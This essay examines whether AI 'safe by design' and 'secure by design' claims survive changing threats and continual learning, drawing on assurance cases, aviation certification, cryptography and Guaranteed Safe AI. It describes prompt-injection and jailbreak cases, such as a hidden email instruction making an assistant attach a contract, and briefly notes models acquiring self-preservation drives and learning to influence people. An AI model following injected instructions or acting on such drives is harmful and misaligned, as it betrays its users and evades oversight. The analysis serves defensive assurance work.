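# Safe-by-design and secure-by-design AI: why critics doubt the claims when threats change and systems keep learning

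## What the claims say and what can change under them

"Safe by design" and "secure by design" describe AI systems whose makers build in protection from the start and can show before release that it is there. Governments use "secure by design" in their guidance to industry, and a few research institutes use "safe by design" for systems they hope to build. Critics answer that this evidence covers one version of a system, in one setting, against the attackers its makers expected, and that all three change after release.

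Engineers distinguish safety from security. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on software for critical systems such as aircraft, define safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security in terms of the harm its surroundings may do to it. An autopilot is unsafe if it puts the aircraft's nose down without being told to, and insecure if a stranger can alter its software. AI developers use "safety" more loosely, for a wide range of harms. Safety and security problems also often occur together in AI systems, because an attacker usually takes control of a system to do harm with it.

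A system is safe by design if its makers specify its safety properties in advance and achieve them through mechanisms they can analyse before release. It is secure by design if they build in protection against attackers from the start, rather than adding it later or leaving it to the customer. Either claim needs assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Developers often set out the evidence in an assurance case (also called a safety case), a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe or secure for a given use.

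### Who makes the claims

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applies the idea to AI. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring, two of the agency's specialists, argue that AI is a type of software and that its makers have the same duties as other software makers. Those duties include treating customers' security as a core business requirement, from the first idea to the product's retirement, and shipping a product that is secure out of the box. Much of what Lai and Spring ask for is ordinary good practice, such as memory-safe programming languages and public identifiers for known flaws. They accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as images crafted to make a car misread the road. But they think these matter mainly once the rest of the software is secure, since an attacker who can take over the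 computer doesn't need to fool the model.

In November 2023 CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 23 cyber security organisations co-sealed, according to CISA (2023). The NCSC called secure by design the guidelines' key principle. The guidelines cover four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Later documents have built on them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary code of thirteen principles that adds a fifth stage for retiring a system. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard with a very similar text.

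Guidance on AI agents, which act through other software as well as answering questions, followed in 2026. Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In August the NCSC urged organisations to run agents in closed-off environments (sandboxing), oversee them and tightly control their access, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

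The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a more ambitious aim. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. In its 2026 statement of purpose, the institute defines safe by design as safety properties that designers specify in advance and achieve by mechanisms "whose guarantees can be analyzed before deployment". The founders value testing for finding failures but point out that no amount of it can establish that an important class of failure is absent.

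Their model is cryptography. Early cipher designers worked ad hoc, patching their ciphers after others broke them. Then researchers defined exactly what "secure" should mean and invented schemes that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions. According to RESI, those schemes have withstood decades of attack and an enormous growth in computing power. This precedent matters for the critics' doubt because the claims held even though attackers changed a great deal. They held largely because the definitions covered every attacker with less than a stated amount of computing power, whatever the method, instead of listing specific attacks.

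Nobody yet knows whether such definitions are possible for the behaviour of an advanced AI system. RESI calls its programme a bet and plans to look for impossibility results as well as guarantees. It also treats it as an open question whether a guarantee about one part still holds when people combine that part with other models, tools and institutions. LawZero (2025), the nonprofit launched by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is also working towards safe-by-design systems, and the "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposals aim for quantitative guarantees of a similar kind.

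### A sound process or a guaranteed product

CISA and RESI use almost the same "by design" phrase for claims of very different strength. The weaker claim is that the maker followed a careful process, which included considering the likely threats, choosing safe default settings, testing before release and planning for repairs. The stronger claim is that the finished product will not do certain things, or will do them only very rarely.

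A successful attack counts against the strong claim, unless it fell outside the conditions the maker stated. It does not refute the weak claim, because attackers sometimes break into systems that were built carefully.

CISA's own definition of secure by design is weak because it requires only that products be built in a way that "reasonably protects" against malicious actors. Lai and Spring, who quote it, expect the ways adversaries use or misuse AI to keep evolving. The NCSC and its partners ask providers to reassess their choice of model regularly as understanding of the threat evolves, and to watch for sudden and gradual changes in the model's behaviour. They describe security incidents as inevitable and want response plans to reflect this. The UK government asks for regular threat reviews, and asks developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user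 feedback or continuous learning.

ETSI uses stronger wording when it requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". On its own, this reads like a guarantee, but ETSI also warns in the same standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, and most of the provisions concern what people must do, document and check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are even more cautious in their May 2026 guidance on agents. They write that unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to assess security risks fully before deployment, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

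These agencies have therefore not forgotten that threats change, and most critics are attacking the strong reading. The weak reading has a different limitation. A customer who knows that the maker followed a sound process still does not know how often the product will fail, or against which attackers. To know that, the customer needs the strong claim, or something close to it.

### The strong claim written out

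The strong claim has five parts, and nobody can check it until its maker has filled in all of them:

*System S, in operating conditions E, against attackers A, has property P with failure probability at most ε.*

- **S** is the whole system: the model, its operator's instructions, its tools, its stored memory and its guardrails. A guardrail is a rule, filter or trained refusal intended to block forbidden inputs, outputs or actions. S may also include a reference monitor, which is a small, fixed program outside the model that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect.
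- **E** stands for the operating conditions, meaning the users, inputs, connected systems and surroundings for which the makers intend the system.
- **A** comes from the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. The hardest case is usually the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response to it.
- **P** is the safety or security property, for example that no confidential file leaves the company without an employee's consent.
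- **ε** (the Greek letter epsilon) is the highest acceptable probability of failure, counted per email, per task or per year.

In symbols, the claim is that for every attacker *a* in A,

Pr(S violates P, given E and *a*) ≤ ε.

The probability averages over the ordinary variety of inputs in E, but the limit has to hold for the worst attacker in A, because attackers choose the inputs that work best for them.

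The unit in which the maker counts ε makes a large difference. Suppose a defence stops all but one in a thousand malicious emails, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one of *n* emails gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is about 63% after 1,000 emails and more than 99% after 5,000. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer emails. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. A low rate on a fixed list of attacks is good evidence about attackers who use that list, but much weaker evidence about attackers who read it and try something else.

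Makers also leave out E, which is just as serious. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that safety only makes sense in relation to an environment, because that is where the hazards are. The US Federal Aviation Administration considers software only as part of a specific function, in a specific airplane that will operate in a specific context, and does not certify it separately. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build their products, are in a harder position because they typically do not know where their models will be used. A developer who calls such a model safe has named S, and perhaps P, but has said little about E. The firm that builds the product has to supply the rest.

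### One email assistant, approved in January and used in December

Suppose a company approves an AI email assistant in January. The assistant reads one employee's inbox and drafts replies, and the employee decides whether to send them. As above, property P is that no confidential file leaves the company without the employee's consent. Before approval, the company's testers try two kinds of attack.

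In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. An employee might ask the assistant for a message that tricks colleagues into revealing their passwords, and get it by calling the request a training exercise. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. An email could contain white text on a white background telling the assistant to attach the latest contract to its reply. The user does nothing wrong and may never see the text. This works because a language model reads the user's request and the email as one stream of words, with no firm barrier between instructions and information. The May 2026 guidance includes a similar case, in which attackers put malicious prompts in phishing emails to make an email-monitoring agent download malware.

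The assistant passes its tests. By December the position is as follows.

| Part of the claim | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| System S | The tested model, which only drafts replies | A newer model, with months of stored notes and permission to send routine replies |
| Conditions E | One inbox, with mail mostly from colleagues | A shared inbox, mail from strangers, a link to the invoicing system |
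| Attackers A | Senders who use well-known injection phrases | Senders who have studied the product and use AI to write thousands of variants |
| P and ε | As tested | The company still relies on January's figures |

The conditions can change even if nobody changes the model. When the company connects the shared inbox and the invoicing system, the assistant receives confidential material from new sources and can leak it by new routes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. They also describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owners reviewed its permissions only when they first deployed it. Other agents gradually came to rely on its output. An attacker then compromised a minor tool that the agent used, inherited the agent's privileges and could approve payments without triggering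 an alarm.

How a new attack affects the claim depends on how the company defined A. If A meant senders who use the phrases on the testers' list, December's attackers fall outside the claim, which is still true but no longer protects anybody. If A meant anyone who can send an email, the claim covered December's attackers from the beginning, and their success against the January version means that the tests missed an existing weakness. Cryptographers define A broadly at the start and then prove the claim for all of it. For an AI system, that proof is difficult, even though the broad definition is easy to write down.

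The system itself can change. Many assistants run on a frozen model, one whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed during use. Such an assistant can still behave differently over time, because the vendor may replace the model, the operator may rewrite its instructions, or the assistant may use notes it saved earlier. The NCSC and its partners warn that changes to data, models or prompts can alter how a system behaves, and they suggest treating major updates like new versions.

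Continual learning goes further by updating a system from new experience while it is in use, without retraining it from scratch. If the assistant learns from the replies that employees accept, its weights change slightly with each update, and there may be no obvious day on which it stops being the system the company tested. Engineers call this gradual change "drift", whether it happens in the system or in its operating conditions. An attacker who can influence the emails or feedback the assistant learns from may also be able to change S itself, an attack known as data poisoning.

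If a company updates its assistant to defend against December's attackers, it changes S, so January's results no longer describe the system it is running. Keeping January's version would preserve the results but leave the company with an old defence against new attackers. ETSI recommends new security testing after every major update, which would replace the outdated results, but more frequent updates would require more testing.

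Even so, a change to one part of the claim need not undo the rest. Suppose the company had added a reference monitor in January that holds any outgoing email with an attachment until the employee clicks to approve it. As long as every email has to go through the monitor, neither cleverer wording in an incoming email nor a new model would get an attachment past that check. But the new link to the invoicing system might let files out unchecked, if it can send files outside the company and the monitor does not cover it. In that case, the protection would still hold against changes in the attackers and the model, but it would no longer cover every way files can leave, because it relied on email being the only one. Assessing any claim that an AI system is safe or secure by design therefore means checking which parts of the claim survive which changes.

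## How fixed software is assured, and how that assurance ages

Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have spent decades showing that their software is safe enough to use. The software stays the same between approved updates, so it is clear which version the safety argument covers. But the work is slow and expensive, and confidence in the result can weaken even when nobody has changed the code.

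### Eight steps for a critical system

Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the traditional process to eight steps. For an autopilot, they go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers describe the environment. This includes the aeroplane, its aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors, with the ways each sensor fails and how often.
2. They write the system requirements, which state what effect the autopilot should have on the environment and leave open how it will do so. In altitude-hold mode, for example, the aircraft should stay within a certain range of its set height.
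3. They look for hazards, meaning circumstances in which the system and its environment could together cause harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements, which limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure.
5. They validate the requirements by checking that these eliminate or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own. If the engineers add a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, they must consider what happens when it fails. They repeat the earlier steps until the results settle.
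6. They specify how the system will work.
7. They build the system and verify it, which means showing that the specification and the finished software satisfy the safety requirements.
8. They write the assurance case, which argues that the other steps together justify the main safety claim. A regulator can then decide whether to let the aircraft into service.

Validation (step 5) and verification (step 7) have very different track records. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They find this striking because the industry uses quite elementary methods, mainly code reviews, testing and static analysis (automatic checks of the program's text), with very little formal proof. They trace all the failures to validation, and often further back to a mistake about the environment, hazards or requirements.

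Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor reading suggested that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the original software used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off the software repeatedly. The crews could not recover, and 346 people died in the two crashes. The software had followed its requirements, so checking the code against them more carefully would not have helped. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and the hazards of a single faulty sensor.

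This record suggests that AI will be harder to assure than fixed software. Engineers of fixed software are good at verification, but a learned model is very hard to verify because nobody understands in detail how it works. They are weakest at foreseeing what the environment will do, and a general-purpose model faces a far more varied environment than an autopilot does.

### Why testing alone is not enough

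*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why more testing, a common demand after a crash, could not be enough. Under US aviation rules, catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that regulators do not expect one during the entire life of all aeroplanes of a given type. Together, those aeroplanes may make up to a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes, so the limit works out at about one failure in a billion hours.

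Suppose that failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through *T* hours with no failures is e^(−λT). To claim with 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a test so long that a system with exactly that rate would have at most a 1% chance of passing it:

e^(−T × 10⁻⁹) ≤ 0.01, so T ≥ −ln(0.01) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours.

That is about 525,000 years. With 1,000 copies of the system running continuously, the test would still take 525 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours. If the engineers then fixed the fault, they would strictly have to restart the count, because the software would be a new version. Bloomfield and Rushby use a less strict rule, by which *n* hours without failure give about an even chance of another *n* without failure. Their rule requires about a billion hours, or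 115,000 years.

Testing can support more modest claims. To show with 99% confidence that an AI system fails on fewer than one task in a thousand, a company needs about 4,600 tasks without a failure, which it could run quickly. But the calculation holds only if the test setting matches the real one, the testers judge every result correctly, and the tasks are a random sample of real use. The last condition fails when an attacker deliberately chooses tasks unlike those tested.

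Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers know more about the software than how it performed in tests. The engineers can trace each requirement through the design and the code, and explain why the program behaves as it does. This gives them good reason to believe, before the final tests, that the program probably contains no dangerous fault.

A little algebra shows how much this belief is worth. Suppose experts are 95% confident that a system has no dangerous fault. Let *x* be the unknown chance that a faulty system would survive *n* hours of testing. If the system passes, the chance that it will run for another 10*n* hours without failure is

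(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

The result is at least about 96% for any value of *x*. If the experts had no reason to think the system fault-free, the 0.95 would drop out and leave *x*¹⁰, which could be close to zero. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the experts' knowledge of the design, and the testing adds protection in case they are wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a more careful version of this reasoning, called conservative Bayesian inference, to build confidence in stages. In the first year, when few aircraft are flying, a maker may need confidence for only about 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing can provide if the design is sound. A year without failures then supports confidence in the next year, when more aircraft are flying. Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised this approach where it rests only on tests and experience.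 Bloomfield and Rushby reply that it is sound if the maker starts with justified confidence in the design, though they accept his point that early users run a greater risk. They also warn that the approach assumes the future will resemble the past, so makers must separately address software updates and exposure to attackers.

Nobody can currently justify a figure like 95% for a learned model. An auditor cannot read its billions of weights as an engineer reads code. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (US National Academies, 2025) therefore cautions that design and code reviews may provide little evidence about whether such components are safe or reliable. It also notes that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Passing a test on one input is therefore weaker evidence about similar inputs than it is in ordinary code, where an engineer can often show that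 the program treats a whole range of inputs alike and then test a few of them.

### Change control

The evidence for a piece of software covers a particular version and configuration. When developers change something, they need to work out how much of the evidence still applies, and industries with strict rules have detailed procedures for this.

The main standard for aviation software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers give each piece of software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives. One is to show through testing that every condition in every decision in the code can by itself affect that decision's outcome. Developers also keep records linking each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it.

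Those links make it practical to change the software. If a developer alters how an autopilot smooths its altitude readings, for example, the team does an impact analysis, using the links, the flow of data and the program's timing to find everything the change could affect. They redo the reviews and tests for those parts and run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what used to work still works. The new version gets its own identity and records. Major changes need the regulator's approval, and if the maker redesigns the aircraft extensively enough, it has to apply for a completely new certificate.

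Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer writes a "security target", which lists the threats, the product's protective functions and the assumptions about its surroundings. An independent laboratory then evaluates the product, traditionally at one of seven levels of depth. The resulting certificate covers one version in its evaluated configuration. If the developer changes the product, the developer submits an impact analysis. The certification body can extend the certificate to the new version if the change is minor, but a major change requires a new evaluation, which may reuse some of the old evidence.

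Under these rules, a customer who installs an urgent security patch may leave the certified configuration, while one who waits stays certified but leaves the flaw unfixed. Skipping the checks is also risky. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Still, repairing software is generally better than leaving it unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet of aircraft significantly safer in the long run, even if they keep flying after someone discovers a fault and some repairs are imperfect.

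An impact analysis starts from a change to the product, so it does not help when only the threats have changed. The European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, adopted in 2024, has a separate procedure in which evaluators reassess an unchanged product against new threats.

### How unchanged software loses assurance

In 2005, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University published a security proof that covered Wi-Fi's "four-way handshake", the exchange of messages in which a device and an access point agree on a new encryption key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven found a way to defeat the encryption without learning the key.

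Their attack exploits a sensible precaution against lost messages. When the device receives the third message, it installs the key and replies with the fourth. If the reply doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third message again. Many devices responded by installing the same key a second time, which reset a counter that makes the encryption of each packet different. An attacker within radio range could cause this by blocking the fourth message. The device would then encrypt new packets the same way as old ones, so an attacker who could guess the contents of one packet could work out the contents of another.

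The proof correctly established that the key stayed secret and that the two sides had identified each other, and both remained true during the attack. But the researchers had not modelled the moment when the device installs the key. In the terms of the strong claim, property P held but was narrower than the protection users needed. Manufacturers could fix the problem with an update that stops a device from reinstalling a key it is already using.

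With processor side channels, the mistake was about the machine the software ran on. A side channel is an unintended way a system reveals information, such as through the time an operation takes. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor briefly use a secret value, then work out the value by measuring which data loads quickly.

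Spectre and Meltdown could leak a program's secrets even if its code was entirely correct. Processors had been guessing ahead since the 1990s, so the weakness existed long before researchers described it. Formal proofs about software usually depend on the hardware working correctly. This is true of seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers proved that its code matches its specification. Their proofs also do not cover leaks through timing. Spectre and Meltdown showed that protecting secrets required more than such proofs covered, although they did not disprove them. The remedies involved changes to operating systems, other software and the processors themselves.

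Sometimes attackers become more capable. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a much larger number. Nobody has proved that this is hard, so cryptographers judge a key by how much computation the best known attack needs, and they use public challenge numbers to track progress.

The factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu broke it first, with an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored*, which reported the result, estimated that a key of this size is about as strong as a 74-bit key in symmetric encryption. Weis (2026) then used Anthropic's Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published the two factors in *RSA-896*. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that AI agents had adapted existing open-source software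 to run on idle graphics processors.

According to the usual formula for the best known factoring method, ignoring its smaller terms, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit number, and a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit one. Ivezic thinks ordinary computers still cannot break 2048-bit keys. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to attack 1024-bit keys with less computation, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, also described keys of 2048 bits or more as secure.

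This kind of ageing is manageable. Cryptographers expected computers and methods to improve, could measure the improvement, and could choose longer keys in advance. The US standards body NIST stopped approving 1024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013, long before these records were set.

A less predictable problem emerged in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. Shao (2026) reported in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* that, three days before the statement, the US National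 Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The new standards use different mathematics that does not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

Initial reactions were calmer. On 3 December, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. In a statement two days later, the companies confirmed weaknesses but did not describe a general collapse.

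The disclosure also qualifies the precedent RESI relies on. A cryptographic proof typically shows that breaking a scheme would mean solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Even if the proof is correct and the definition of security is well chosen, the scheme becomes insecure if the problem turns out to be easier than the experts thought.

The replacement schemes also need monitoring. Two of NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, unrelated to the weaknesses it disclosed in December. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concluded that using the attack against the current standards would take vastly more computation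 than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. But the result means that making the schemes larger would improve their security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum standards, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems so that operators can replace any one scheme quickly.

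AI is also making it easier to find and exploit ordinary mistakes in software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, so they could use it to secure their software. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model itself and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

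In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on two skills, exploiting known flaws and finding new ones. Across about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the first skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was less sure of the model's advantage in finding new flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding.

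The software library curl is a counterexample. Developers had already checked its code heavily, reportedly with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. This is one project, but it suggests that thorough checking still protects against a much stronger searcher. Elsewhere, the model found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, so the long record without known flaws had partly reflected how much effort people could put into looking.

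Defenders can use the same tools. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, argues that they gain more than attackers from finding a flaw, because a patch can close it for good. The benefit depends on customers installing the patch. Large organisations often test updates first in case they break something, and some older devices cannot accept updates at all. Schneier also doubts that AI systems will fix flaws as easily as they find them, because a repair requires a broader understanding of the software. Delays are a particular problem for certified products. If attackers can build a working exploit in hours, a recertification that takes months leaves the product exposed for a long time.

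### What differs for AI

AI developers can also write the wrong requirements, overlook an assumption or face stronger attackers than they expected. These problems are worse for AI because developers release new versions often and operating conditions vary so much. But a company that runs a frozen model can give it a version number, record its configuration and repeat the tests after each update, much as a firewall maker would.

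*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on systems of AI agents, argues that AI challenges three assumptions behind traditional assurance cases: that the product is fairly stable, that the evidence is fairly stable, and that people are in charge of changes. AI tools may select, summarise or produce some of the evidence, and changes may come too quickly for people to update the case by hand. The paper still treats assurance cases as one of the most important tools available. Rapid change also makes ordinary software harder to assure, particularly now that AI writes so much of it.

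The differences in kind arise because developers do not write down a learned model's behaviour as a design. They therefore cannot use knowledge of the design to make up for the tests they are unable to run. This may be acceptable for everyday risks, but it removes the main support for a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

It also undermines impact analysis. An aviation engineer can trace a changed line of code to the requirements and tests it affects. Further training may change a great many of a model's weights at once, and no record links particular weights to particular requirements. The developer can measure what changed on chosen tests but has no comparable way to show that everything else stayed the same. In principle, even a small update calls for repeating the whole evaluation.

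Repairs to trained models have the same weakness. A developer who trains a model to resist an attack can show that it now resists the examples in the test, but usually has to do more testing to find out whether it will resist a reworded version. By contrast, once manufacturers had stopped devices from reinstalling a key, engineers could explain why that attack no longer worked, including variants nobody had tried.

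These differences apply to the model, but not necessarily to everything around it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying as little as possible on the learned component and surrounding it with simpler "guards", at least some of which engineers can assure by the traditional steps. The reference monitor in the email example is one such guard: it needs no machine learning, so its makers can certify it and control changes to it like any other software. A guard for a self-driving car is harder to build because it has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which generally takes machine learning. It then needs guards of its own.

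## Mathematical guarantees for AI and the assumptions they rest on

Engineers can assure a simple guard much as they assure an autopilot, but they have no comparable way to establish what a large learned model will do. Two research programmes try to provide one using mathematics. Guaranteed Safe AI surrounds an AI system with models and proofs, so that nobody needs to understand the system itself. Scientist AI changes how developers train the system, so that it has no goals of its own. Both offer guarantees that depend on stated assumptions, and the dispute is mostly about whether those assumptions can be true of the real world and stay true after release.

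### How Guaranteed Safe AI works

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) also think that testing alone is not enough, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Later, with a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

Their framework has three parts, which together produce a fourth:

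1. The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. The **safety specification** defines, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
3. The **verifier** is a program that checks whether the system, or a particular action it proposes, meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.
4. If the check succeeds, the verifier issues a **certificate**. This may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Other people can check the certificate without trusting whoever produced it.

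These parts supply most of what the strong claim needs. The world model describes the operating conditions E and, for security, what the attackers A can do. The specification is P, and the certificate gives ε. But the certificate applies to the real world only as far as the world model describes it correctly.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model may be a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, a causal model that experts have audited line by line, or a description that engineers have derived from the laws of physics. A verifier may only run a few improvised tests, or it may produce a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough for a real guarantee.

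The AI system itself can remain a black box. If every action has to pass the verifier first, it doesn't matter how developers trained the system or why it proposed the action. This is an advantage for systems that change after release. Once the specification and tools exist, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that checking each new version will require far fewer resources than repeating a full set of tests.

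### A robot that can always stop

Suppose a learned planner steers a robot around a warehouse. The specification requires the robot to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The world model includes four assumptions: obstacles stand still, the sensor detects them from at least 10 metres away, the brakes respond within 0.5 seconds, and they slow the robot by at least 4 m/s each second. A small program outside the planner limits the speed to 6 m/s and applies the brakes as soon as the sensor detects an obstacle.

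At speed *v*, with delay *τ* and deceleration *a*, the robot needs a distance of *vτ* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. This distance grows with speed and delay, and shrinks as the brakes grip better. The worst case is therefore the highest speed with the longest delay and the weakest braking:

6 × 0.5 + 6² / (2 × 4) = 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 metres.

That is less than 10 metres, so the robot always stops in time. This single calculation covers every combination of speed, delay and grip within the stated range, which no number of test drives could do. The proof also holds for any planner, including a replacement, one that keeps learning, or one controlled by an attacker, as long as the planner cannot interfere with the speed limit or the brakes.

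If someone spills oil on the floor and the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 3 + 12 = 15 metres to stop. If it first sees a pallet 10 metres away, it will hit the pallet at about 3.9 m/s. The certificate is still correct, but it doesn't cover oily floors.

A forklift driving towards the robot at 5 m/s causes a different kind of failure. The robot takes two seconds to stop, during which the forklift covers 10 metres. The two would need to be 17.5 metres apart to avoid a collision. No measurement has moved outside its permitted range, because the engineers left moving obstacles out of the model and so set no range for them.

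Dalrymple and colleagues tell developers to assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI will create new situations. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make safety figures from earlier test drives less reliable.

A certificate can allow for errors in the world model by giving a probability. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the guaranteed probability is about 92% for a day, 55% for a week and 7% for thirty days. These are lower limits, so the system may do much better, but the guarantee weakens quickly with time. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after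 which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. The value of ε is hard to find because it depends on how often the world departs from the model, which no proof inside the model can establish.

### Where the UK's Safeguarded AI programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to put these ideas into practice. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

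The programme has since changed direction. Nora Ammann took over as director from David Dalrymple, who remains a technical adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than the agency expected and timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The agency moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building better formal modelling and proof tools for fleets of AI agents to use.

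It also cancelled the second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although first-round projects continue. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, which suggests how much work even a narrow world model takes.

Cybersecurity is now the first application. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to try to break them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

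ARIA changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change does not show that gatekeepers are technically impossible. The programme's main goal is now to guarantee things that AI produces, such as code and control systems. This is easier because a computer program is already a precise set of symbols, so the gap between the mathematical description and the thing it describes is smaller than for a power grid or a hospital. No one has yet tested whether a reliable gatekeeper can be put around a powerful general-purpose agent.

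### Scientist AI and its Predictor

Scientist AI, the approach Bengio is pursuing at LawZero, addresses dangers from inside the AI system. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace many of these dangers to goals that nobody specified. Models learn by imitating human writing and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers that evaluators like, which encourages a model to influence people rather than just inform them.

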